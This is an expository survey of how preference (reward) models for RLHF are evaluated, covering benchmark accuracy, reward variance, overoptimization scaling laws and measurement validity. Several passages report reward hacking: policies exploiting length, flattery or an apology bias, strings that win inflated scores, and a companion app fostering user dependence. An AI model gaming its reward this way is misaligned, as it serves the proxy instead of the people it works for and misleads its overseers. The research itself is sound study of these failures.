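| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

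In the first row, an improvement of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a preference model that scored 55.6, and the lowest-scoring of the nine preference models produced a better policy than the highest-scoring one. In the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.26, which is too close to zero to be meaningful with only nine runs. The benchmark did identify the sabotaged models, so developers can use it to rule out very bad preference models, but not to rank decent ones.

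The preference models in the third row, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the model from which a preference model or policy descends. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model, but even the small difference between them seems to have been enough to limit the gains from PPO. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the PPO runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

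A preference model's base model slightly affects its scores. Malik and colleagues had preference models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Preference models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives somewhat higher than other preference models did. The tendency remained after the researchers separated the models by training data.

This preference alone doesn't explain the PPO results. In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based preference models judged the Tulu policy's ordinary responses better than the others did. They failed only after training began to change what the policy wrote. Perhaps their scores become unreliable sooner when the drifting policy comes from another model family, but the experiment rests on three runs and can't confirm this. PPE's DPO results show no such clear pattern. Neither of the two InternLM2 preference models is derived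 from Llama, and one trained the third-best Llama policy while the other finished near the bottom.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring preference model and train a new one from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. They checked other benchmarks, including PPE and the original RewardBench, and none predicted the PPO results well across different lineages.

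Some benchmarks predict downstream performance better when they resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces one such benchmark, CARE, and reports results for policies trained with 17 preference models. Scores on CARE explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the policies' performance, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10 percent. The papers introducing PPE, CARE and *Personalized RewardBench* all present evidence that these benchmarks predict downstream results better than their rivals. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, since the people who build a benchmark usually choose the downstream test as well.

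### Separating the preference model from the rest of the training

A downstream result depends on the whole training process. If the policy turns out badly, the cause may be the preference model, the training algorithm, the starting policy, the prompts or the settings. The Llama-based preference models would have seemed poor from the PPO results alone, but the best available from the best-of-16 results alone. The spread of scores across a policy's responses also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

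Lambert and Calandra recommend holding the other parts of the process fixed while studying one of them. Frick and colleagues did this in PPE by using the same starting policy, prompts and responses for every preference model, so the differences between the nine trained policies come from the preference models and from chance. But they note that their result depends on the policy and algorithm they used, and that a preference model may need different qualities to work well with PPO.

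Tuning can also hide a preference model's weakness. For each preference model, Malik and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the best policy from any point in training. This is a fair way to find out what a preference model can achieve, but a run that peaked early and then got much worse could look the same as one that stayed good. A developer choosing a preference model would want to know which of these happened.

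Researchers have also tried to make accuracy more relevant to training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Its adjusted versions of accuracy usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

### Votes and benchmarks as the final yardstick

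Downstream testing is still subject to the problems of human judgment. PPE measured downstream performance with Chatbot Arena votes, the same kind of data that many preference models learn from. If voters favour confident answers and miss factual errors, a preference model that has learned this habit will train a policy that wins more votes, and so will score well on a downstream test. When Frick and colleagues used Arena scores adjusted for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the tests with checkable answers predicted them as well as before. Accuracy on votes had therefore probably been predicting, in part, voters' taste for style.

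Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by mostly using questions with checkable answers. They describe human choices as subjective and say they wanted a more objective target. As a result, their benchmark covers only part of what people want from a preference model. For the safety questions, they left out subjective matters, underspecified requests and requests that treat the model as a person, because developers still disagree about how a model should respond. Those are the cases where it matters most whose preferences the scores represent. A preference model could get every question on RewardBench 2 right and still favor one group's view of a contested moral question.

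A high score on such tests is still useful, because a preference model that rewards wrong arithmetic is bad by any standard. But the score is weak evidence of how well the model judges tone, tact or disputed values.

### One preference model, several uses

Judging a preference model by the policy it trains makes the most sense when a developer trains one policy for one purpose and then discards the model. Many preference models have several uses. Developers may use the same model to filter training data, label pairs for DPO, supply rewards for PPO and choose among finished responses, and other teams may download it for products its developers never considered. A single downstream test covers only one of these uses.

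An economic argument in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) helps show what that test leaves out. In this theoretical paper, which has no experiments, Gans analyzes when developers should build preferences into a model during training and when they should apply them afterwards. He proves that RLHF never makes the expected result worse if the objective is stable and the scores match true quality. But if different situations call for different trade-offs, a policy trained hard on one trade-off gives up responses that would have been better under another.

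Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A medical reference tool weights accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, so A scores 0.75 overall and B scores 0.62. A companion app reverses the weights, so A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.78. A policy strongly optimized for the first set of weights will write A nearly every time, even for the companion app. A developer who kept both responses available and chose between them later could get 0.75 in the medical tool and 0.78 in the companion app.

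Gans recommends training the models that score responses to predict well-calibrated probabilities that a response is acceptable, and leaving trade-offs to later decisions such as thresholds or best-of-N sampling. But choosing afterwards means generating several responses each time, and if that is too slow or expensive, training one trade-off into the policy can be better. The proof also assumes that the later choice always finds the best response, but a real preference model will sometimes pick a worse one.

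Gans's argument extends to preference models that several teams share, though Gans doesn't discuss them. A preference model that scores accuracy and warmth separately could serve both the medical tool and the companion app. One that reports only the overall scores, 0.75 and 0.62, suits the medical tool but misleads the companion app's developers. If developers test only on the medical tool, both preference models pick response A and get the same grade.

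## Why accuracy, usefulness and faithfulness come apart

Held-out accuracy weights every comparison equally, but best-of-N sampling and RLHF favor the responses that the preference model scores highest. A preference model can therefore get most comparisons right and still steer a policy toward the wrong response.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and people rank them a, b, c, d from best to worst. A preference model that ranks them b, a, c, d gets one of the six pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 83 percent, but in best-of-4 sampling it picks b. A model that ranks them a, d, c, b gets three pairs wrong, which is no better than guessing, but it picks the best response, a.

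Accuracy measures how often a model picks the better of two responses, so with only two to choose from, the more accurate model would pick the better one more often. With more responses, accuracy becomes a worse guide, unless the ranking is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling.

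RLHF gives even more weight to the top-scored responses, because the factor exp(score/β) in its ideal policy makes a high score count far more than a middling one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from its analysis of this objective that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm. One of its examples is a model that ranks every response correctly except the best ones, whose order it reverses. If the reversed group is the top 10 percent, two random responses both fall into it only 1 percent of the time, so the model is 99 percent accurate. Given 1,000 responses, its top-scored response would be roughly the hundredth best.

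Errors in scoring weaker responses can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports that training can stall on responses with mediocre scores, so a preference model that scores a mediocre response too low may stop the policy from settling on it.

### Correct rankings with scores too close together

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose now that people rank four responses c, b, a, d from best to worst, and that the policy almost always writes a or b. Both preference models in this table rank the responses in that order.

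| Response | How often the policy writes it | Score from the flat model | Score from the spread-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 49% | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| b | 49% | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| c | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The two models differ in reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score, with each response weighted by how often the policy generates it. The variance is about 0.005 for the flat model, nearly all from the two rare responses, and about 0.093 for the spread-out model.

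Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest setting, the push on a response equals its probability times how far its score is above that average. For response b, the push is 0.49 × 0.0051 = 0.0025 with the flat model and 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.147 with the spread-out one, nearly 60 times as strong. With the flat model, the policy learns little until it samples c or d.

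Razin and colleagues prove three theorems about this effect. The first shows that the training time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both true quality and the preference model's score. The proof shows that low variance flattens the objective around the starting policy and keeps the slope from steepening quickly, so the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region.

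The second theorem is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate preference model that makes training as slow as you like, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but trains the policy quickly. The inaccurate model trains quickly because it scores one good response far above all the others, much like the model that ranked a first and the rest backwards. How quickly it trains the policy depends on how often the starting policy produces that response.

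The third theorem is that the right preference model depends on the starting policy. For example, two preference models might each give a high score to only one response, with each model favouring a different good response. A policy that almost never writes the response one model favours will learn very slowly from that model, but may learn quickly from the other. A ranking of preference models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for every developer.

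All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples. The last two also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible response to each prompt. In a real language model, training on one response changes the probabilities of many others. The theorems also show only that such preference models exist, not how common they are.

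They also concern the speed of training, not where it would eventually end. With β at 0.05, the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective would write c 99.5 percent of the time under the flat model but only 53 percent of the time under the spread-out one, where it would write b nearly all the rest of the time. So with unlimited training, the flat model would produce the better policy. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, and by then the spread-out model could have produced a much better policy than the flat one.

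### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. In place of human judgment, they used the scores of an existing preference model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. They then trained five preference models on ArmoRM's choices, varying how many comparisons came from the policy's own responses and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100, so they put all the models' scores on the same scale before comparing them.

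| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

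The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models. Across the six models other than ArmoRM itself, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

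For the first couple of passes, training with some of the imperfect models produced higher true quality than training with ArmoRM, whose scores defined true quality in the experiment. That advantage faded with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

Six models are very few for a correlation, and one of them was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship can differ for other preference models. We can conclude from the result that accuracy isn't enough, but not that it is harmful.

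High variance in a preference model's scores isn't enough either. Another experiment used four public preference models to train several policies, and which model worked best depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the model's own score, but no matching rise in true quality. Scaling up the scores of a low-variance model doesn't fix it, because this amplifies the noise in the training signal along with the variance. In preliminary tests, scaling did not change the results.

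Reward variance may partly explain why training runs are hard to compare. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) found that how well the optimisation went predicted a policy's performance better than the choice of objective did. If a run fails because the reward model's scores are too close together, a developer could easily and wrongly blame how the model ranks responses.

### Responses that the test never covered

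*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

A held-out test can easily miss a rare but serious flaw in a preference model. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 times, and the preference model scores it 1.0 above everything else. A test set of 2,000 comparisons drawn from the policy contains 4,000 responses, and has about a two in three chance of including none of the bad ones. Even in a huge test set, the flaw would lower accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The harm it does depends on how the preference model is used. In best-of-16 sampling, the bad response would reach the user about once in 600 prompts, but a policy that maximises the reward with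 a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 would write it more than 99.99 percent of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this problem. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of that size, so they had a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller preference models on these, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against each one while tracking the gold score. The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

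best-of-N: gold score = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and γ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. In the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at d = α/2γ, and past d = α/γ the responses are worse than the starting policy's. In best-of-N sampling, d grows slowly with the number of responses, from about 1.4 for 16 responses to 3.2 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

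Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a preference model may learn to favour length without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any rater saw, a problem the researchers had seen in other experiments. Gans describes the same failure by splitting the score into a true part and a spurious part, which may rise together in the training comparisons but not in a new policy's responses.

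This experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition. Real overoptimisation could therefore start earlier or go further than the curves suggest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's judgments, for DPO and related methods, which train no separate preference model. The reinforcement learning formula fit well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact formula probably matters less than the general shape of the curve. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats overoptimisation as the combined effect of many shortcuts, including length and flattery.

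The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape depends on whether the preference model's errors raise the scores of the responses that optimisation makes more likely.

How far developers can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the possible improvement that grows roughly as

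√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing more divergence stops helping once K passes about log M. Data has sharply diminishing returns too. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best improvement reached, but for the smallest models, plain log M fit about equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and nobody has yet checked the law with human raters or a policy that changes during training.

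### Experiments on accuracy and the trained policy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a preference model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. The researchers trained ten preference models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much a policy improved when trained on the copy with how much one improved when trained on the gold standard.

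Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, though both correlations are fairly strong by most standards. Still, models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. Even at similar accuracy, quality declined as N grew for almost no copies with one gold standard, but for nearly all of them with another.

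The experiment also supports the idea that errors among high-ranking responses matter more under heavy optimisation. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared high-ranking responses with middling ones, while comparisons between middling and low-ranking responses were more informative for best-of-N sampling. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards high-ranking responses, where the preference model has to make finer distinctions.

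The ten preference models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped, and some of the gold standards had also learned from flipped labels. Preference models used in practice differ in their data, base models and training methods, so accuracy may well predict less for them. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent combinations.

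*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate preference models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The researchers trained preference models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and saved versions at many points in training. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 for factuality and 44 to 70 for completeness. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, with PPO. The best policies came from preference models with accuracy in the middle of each range.

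The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three other preference models graded the policies, with accuracies of 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent, at most about a point above the best models under test. A grader that is wrong on three comparisons in ten may also rank the policies wrongly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used only one dataset and one preference model architecture.

Their explanation is that very accurate preference models lead to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted preference model would normally do worse. Reward variance fits only some of the results. The best preference models for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less varied scores.

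### When accuracy does predict results

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted which policies voters preferred. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results but, among decent preference models, did not predict PPO results. These findings are compatible if we consider what kind of errors preference models make and how hard developers optimise against those models.

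If a preference model's errors are pure noise, its accuracy is a good guide to how much of a rise in score reflects better quality. Wen and colleagues assume normally distributed quality and independent normal noise, in which case accuracy alone determines this share. It is half at 75 percent accuracy and about nine tenths at 90 percent. Systematic errors, such as scoring apologies too highly, break this relationship because optimisation favours the responses that the model overrates.

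Best-of-N sampling stays close to the starting policy, so such errors have less chance to dominate. The same is true of Frick and colleagues' DPO runs, which used a fixed batch of the starting policy's own responses. PPO keeps generating new responses from a changing policy, so a test on old responses becomes less relevant as training goes on.

The range of preference models being compared also matters, as Malik and colleagues' sabotaged models showed. When all the models are fairly good, differences in how they space their scores or in a few high-scoring errors can easily outweigh a few points of accuracy.

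Accuracy is also more predictive when it is measured on the prompts the policy will train on. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measured accuracy both on such prompts and on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at identifying the best preference model, and it correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, accuracy became less informative as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts.

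It's less clear whether the test responses should come from the policy too. Zhang and Ranganath object to accuracy on fixed pairs because it ignores how likely the policy is to write those responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, preference models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses. Their preference models differed only in label noise, so each was probably about as unreliable on the policy's responses as on other models' responses. Developers choosing among preference models trained on different data should probably test them on their own policy's responses.

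### Faithful scores and useful scores

A faithful preference model can train a policy badly. In the table of four responses, the flat model's scores imply that 50.2 percent of people prefer b to a, while the spread-out model's scores imply 65 percent. If people are almost evenly split, the flat model is the faithful one, but its scores for a and b differ too little for reinforcement learning to learn much from them. The spread-out model exaggerates the preference and moves the policy to b much faster.

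Wen and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They also measured calibration error, the gap between the probabilities implied by a preference model's scores and the gold-standard choices. Its correlation with the policy's results was only 0.17 for best-of-N sampling and 0.06 for PPO. A developer who selected preference models by calibration would have learned almost nothing about which one trains the best policy.

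An unfaithful model can also train a policy well. The model that ranks a first but puts b, c and d in reverse order gets half of all pairs wrong, yet it leads the policy to a, the response people like best. That is fine for a developer who only wants a, but the model would be bad for studying what people think of b, c and d, or for choosing among them when a is unavailable.

Suppose a preference model scores the careful answer about the sky 5.0 above the chatty one. That gap implies that more than 99 people in 100 prefer the careful answer, when actually 73 do. With β at 0.05 and enough training, this model leads to practically the same policy as one with the correct gap of 1.0, so downstream tests such as users' votes can't detect the error.

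## What a sociotechnical standard would specify

A sociotechnical standard for preference models accounts for the people a model represents and affects, and for how developers use it. Lambert and colleagues made an early case for one in 2023. They complained that, in practice, "the reward model is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task", and they wanted developers to decide openly what a model of human preferences should contain.

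### The premises behind RLHF

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF back to control theory, where an engineer can write down the goal, such as moving a machine with the least energy, and tell when a controller has reached it. The reward for a given action in a given situation is also fixed. RLHF applies the same mathematics to people's preferences, which change over time and have no known optimum. For example, we can't check whether a policy has found the best possible explanation of the sky, because nobody can say what that would be.

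The researchers distinguish assumptions, which the older theories state openly, from presumptions, which engineers rely on without stating them. The four assumptions are that people have preferences and goals, that researchers can measure all of them, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that an optimal solution exists. The six presumptions are:

- An algorithm can find the optimal solution with finite data, even in a complex setting.
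- Rewards remain a good target even though people's preferences change with time and context.
- Choices between pairs of responses are an adequate basis for human values.
- One model can represent many people by combining their preferences.
- The model's only preferences come from the comparisons that developers collected.
- RLHF draws on all of those preferences evenly.

Experiments can test some of these premises. Malik and colleagues found that a preference model's base model slightly affects its scores, which counts against the idea that all its preferences come from the comparisons it was trained on. Other premises are philosophical, such as the premise that preferences exist. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who doubt this and treat preferences as a convenient summary of habits, social norms, duties and legal constraints.

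They also list questions for developers. Do paid raters follow their instructions or their own values? How many people does it take to represent a population? Should a choice about healthcare carry the same weight as one about food?

### Lambert's proposals and properties

Held-out comparisons mix many people and situations, so a single accuracy figure hides conflicts between them. Lambert and colleagues therefore propose controlled test cases, in which the person who writes the test knows what should change the score. For example, a researcher can reword a response without changing its meaning and check that its score stays the same. RewardBench, which Lambert helped build a year later, applied a similar idea to correct and incorrect answers.

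Under the proposed standard, developers would also test the safety of the preference model itself, not only of the policy. They would compare its scores for harmful and neutral texts. They would also search for strings that earn unexpectedly high scores, since a policy might find the same strings during training.

Lambert and colleagues' remaining proposal is to state what the preference model should and should not encode. For example, a developer might write that the model should reward factual accuracy but not agreement with a user's politics. They expect such statements to let more people take part in decisions about the model and to reduce harm, though they admit that performance may suffer in the short term.

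In a post on his blog, Interconnects, Lambert had already listed some properties of a good preference model: uncertainty, "specific transfer properties", user-tunability and interpretability. The list ends in "etc." and the post doesn't define its terms. Uncertainty presumably means that the scores show when people disagree or when the model has too little data. Transfer would mean that the model still works on new prompts, people and tasks. A user-tunable model lets people adjust what it rewards, and an interpretable one lets them see why a response scored well. Neither the post nor the later paper gives tests for these properties or thresholds for passing them.

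### Preference as something to measure

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social status. They call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from computer systems arise when developers confuse a construct with the observable quantity that stands in for it.

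One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where models helped choose patients for extra care by predicting each patient's future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Such a model can predict costs very accurately and still be wrong about needs, because patients with poor access to care cost less. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

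Held-out accuracy has the same limitation, because it uses recorded choices as a stand-in for preferences.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. For a medical chatbot, the background concept would be everything people might mean by a good answer. The systematized concept would be an explicit definition, such as "the answer most patients would choose after a doctor has pointed out any errors". The instruments would be the raters' guidelines, the rating interface and the preference model, and the measurements would be the scores.

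Separating these levels helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who thinks doctors should judge the answers instead of patients is disputing the definition, while someone who thinks the interface makes errors hard to spot is disputing an instrument. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument. People without technical training then have no explicit definition to argue about.

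### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement reliable if similar inputs, possibly at different times, give similar outputs. Most scalar preference models give the same text the same score every time, so repeating the test is weak evidence of reliability. A better test is to train the model again on a fresh sample of comparisons from the same people. Suppose the score gap between the two sky answers is 1.0 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. The first model then predicts that 73 percent of people prefer answer A, and the second predicts 55 percent. Both models rank A first, but the percentages differ too much for a developer to rely on either.

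A measurement is valid to the degree that it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Two are fairly simple: whether the results look plausible, and whether they support what researchers already know about the construct. The other five apply to preference models as follows:

- Content validity is the extent to which a measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. If a developer wants to know how strongly each person feels, labels that say only "chosen" and "rejected" leave out part of the construct.
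- Convergent validity is agreement with other, well-validated measures of the same construct. A developer could compare the scores with what people say about the same responses in long interviews. Agreement with another preference model trained on the same comparisons would be false reassurance, since both models could share a fault.
- Discriminant validity means that a measurement doesn't accidentally capture a different construct. Scores shouldn't rise when someone pads a response with empty sentences. Some correlation with length is fine, because people may want more detail.
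- Predictive validity is the ability to predict relevant facts that played no part in the measurement, such as which medical answers patients still find useful a month later. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predicting held-out data, so held-out accuracy doesn't count.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. A preference model that gives a low score to any text containing a slur may seem safe, but it could teach a policy to refuse a user who wants help writing about abuse they have suffered. Wallach and colleagues warn of similar censorship when developers suppress demeaning text.

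Downstream performance is some evidence of predictive and consequential validity, but it says little about the other three aspects.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies this framework to language models that act as judges, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. Developers should respond differently to each problem. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), if a measure is unreliable, researchers may be able to keep their theory and improve the implementation. If it is invalid, it may still suit another purpose. For example, a preference model that measures politeness instead of helpfulness could still work as a politeness filter.

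### What evaluation metrics can teach

Researchers who build automatic metrics for translation and summarization have faced many of the same problems for years. Yet *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that fewer than 10 percent of citations were between that field and research on preference models.

Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs in a preference-model benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. For translations into English, it did far worse than GPT-4o. Developers should compare a general preference model with specialized metrics where these exist, but they can't assume that the specialized metric will be more accurate.

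Another of Gehrmann's experiments shows why agreement between two models is weak evidence of validity. Language models judged whether a news article supported a summary of it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89 percent of the time, but the language models matched the human labels only 70 to 74 percent of the time. Noisy labels could explain part of the difference, since the raters themselves agreed only 73 percent of the time. But a model trained specifically for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the labels, while none of the language models exceeded 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably shared some tendencies that the raters didn't have.

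Metrics researchers also test separately whether a metric correctly ranks whole systems and individual outputs, because it can do well at one and badly at the other. Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks for preference models report results for individual outputs and check calibration, which RewardBench 2 does not do.

A general benchmark may be a poor way to compare preference models, because each model reflects its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Gehrmann therefore calls for public standards and for developers to be open about the policies behind their models.

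### Turning the properties into tests

The table lists Lambert's four properties and four others that follow from his proposals with Gilbert and Zick or from measurement theory. Lambert did not specify the tests, which are one way to make the properties concrete.

| Property | Question | Test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Whose preferences do the scores match? | Compare scores with the choices of people sampled from each group in the intended population | Accuracy is near its ceiling for one group and far below it for another |
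| Reliability | Do scores stay stable when nothing relevant changes? | Reword responses without changing their meaning, and retrain on fresh comparisons | Rankings reverse, or gaps between scores change a lot |
| Uncertainty | Do scores show how divided people are? | Collect many votes per pair and compare the split with the predicted probability | The model predicts 99 percent agreement where people split 73/27 |
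| Transfer | Does the model work outside its training data? | Test it on new topics, languages and users, and on the trained policy's responses | Accuracy or calibration drops sharply |
| User-tunability | Can people change what the model rewards? | Let users state what they want, then compare the new scores with their choices | Scores ignore the request or change in unrelated ways |
| Interpretability | Can people find out why a response scored high? | Use the explanation to predict how an edit will change the score, then make the edit | The score doesn't change as predicted |
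| Safety | Do harmful or meaningless texts score high? | Score harmful and neutral texts, and search for strings that raise scores | A harmful answer beats a suitable refusal, or a nonsense string raises the score |
| Consequences | Who is better or worse off when developers use the scores? | Compare the policy's answers to different groups before and after training | One group's answers get worse |

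Measurement theory doesn't supply the pass marks. Wallach and colleagues write that nobody has a definitive answer to how valid an instrument must be, though high-stakes uses call for stronger evidence. They also advise testing an instrument again whenever someone uses it in a new context.

Developers can still set a tolerance before they see the results. For example, when the model predicts 73 percent agreement, a developer might require the true figure to be within three percentage points. Checking this takes about 840 independent votes on pairs with that predicted probability. A medical chatbot might need a tighter tolerance than a poetry generator. Averaging all eight properties into one grade would be a mistake, because good results on reworded text could hide a failure to reflect the preferences of a whole group of people.

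### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think developers shouldn't aim at preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. One rater may choose the careful answer about the sky because it is accurate, and another because it sounds formal. Their recorded choices are identical, but they would choose differently if the formal answer were wrong. A model that learns only from choices can't reliably tell which reason to apply to a new case.

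They also argue that people sometimes can't weigh their values on a single scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without considering them equally good. A scalar preference model can't represent this, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

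A developer could look for pairs of responses that a rater can't compare by slightly improving one response and asking the rater again. A rater who thought the two were exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, but a rater who couldn't compare them often still won't have a preference.

Tan and colleagues accept scalar scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. For general assistants, they would replace preferences with standards for a good assistant, and everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. But "a good assistant" is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. Developers would still have to show that their scores measure it reliably and validly, so most of the tests in the table would apply.

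A harder problem is that an AI system can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, so satisfying those preferences can't show whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped their wishes. A companion app could satisfy its users more each month by making them dependent on it. Developers can detect such changes by surveying the same people repeatedly over several months. The surveys won't show whether the changes are acceptable, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

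### Raters or a written specification

A developer may want the preference model to follow a written policy instead of the raters' preferences. Suppose the policy requires any answer about chest pain to recommend emergency care, but 80 of 100 raters prefer a shorter answer that leaves this out. A model that follows the policy would agree with 20 percent of the raters on this pair.

Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works more like this than its name suggests. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves, so their choices are evidence about those criteria.

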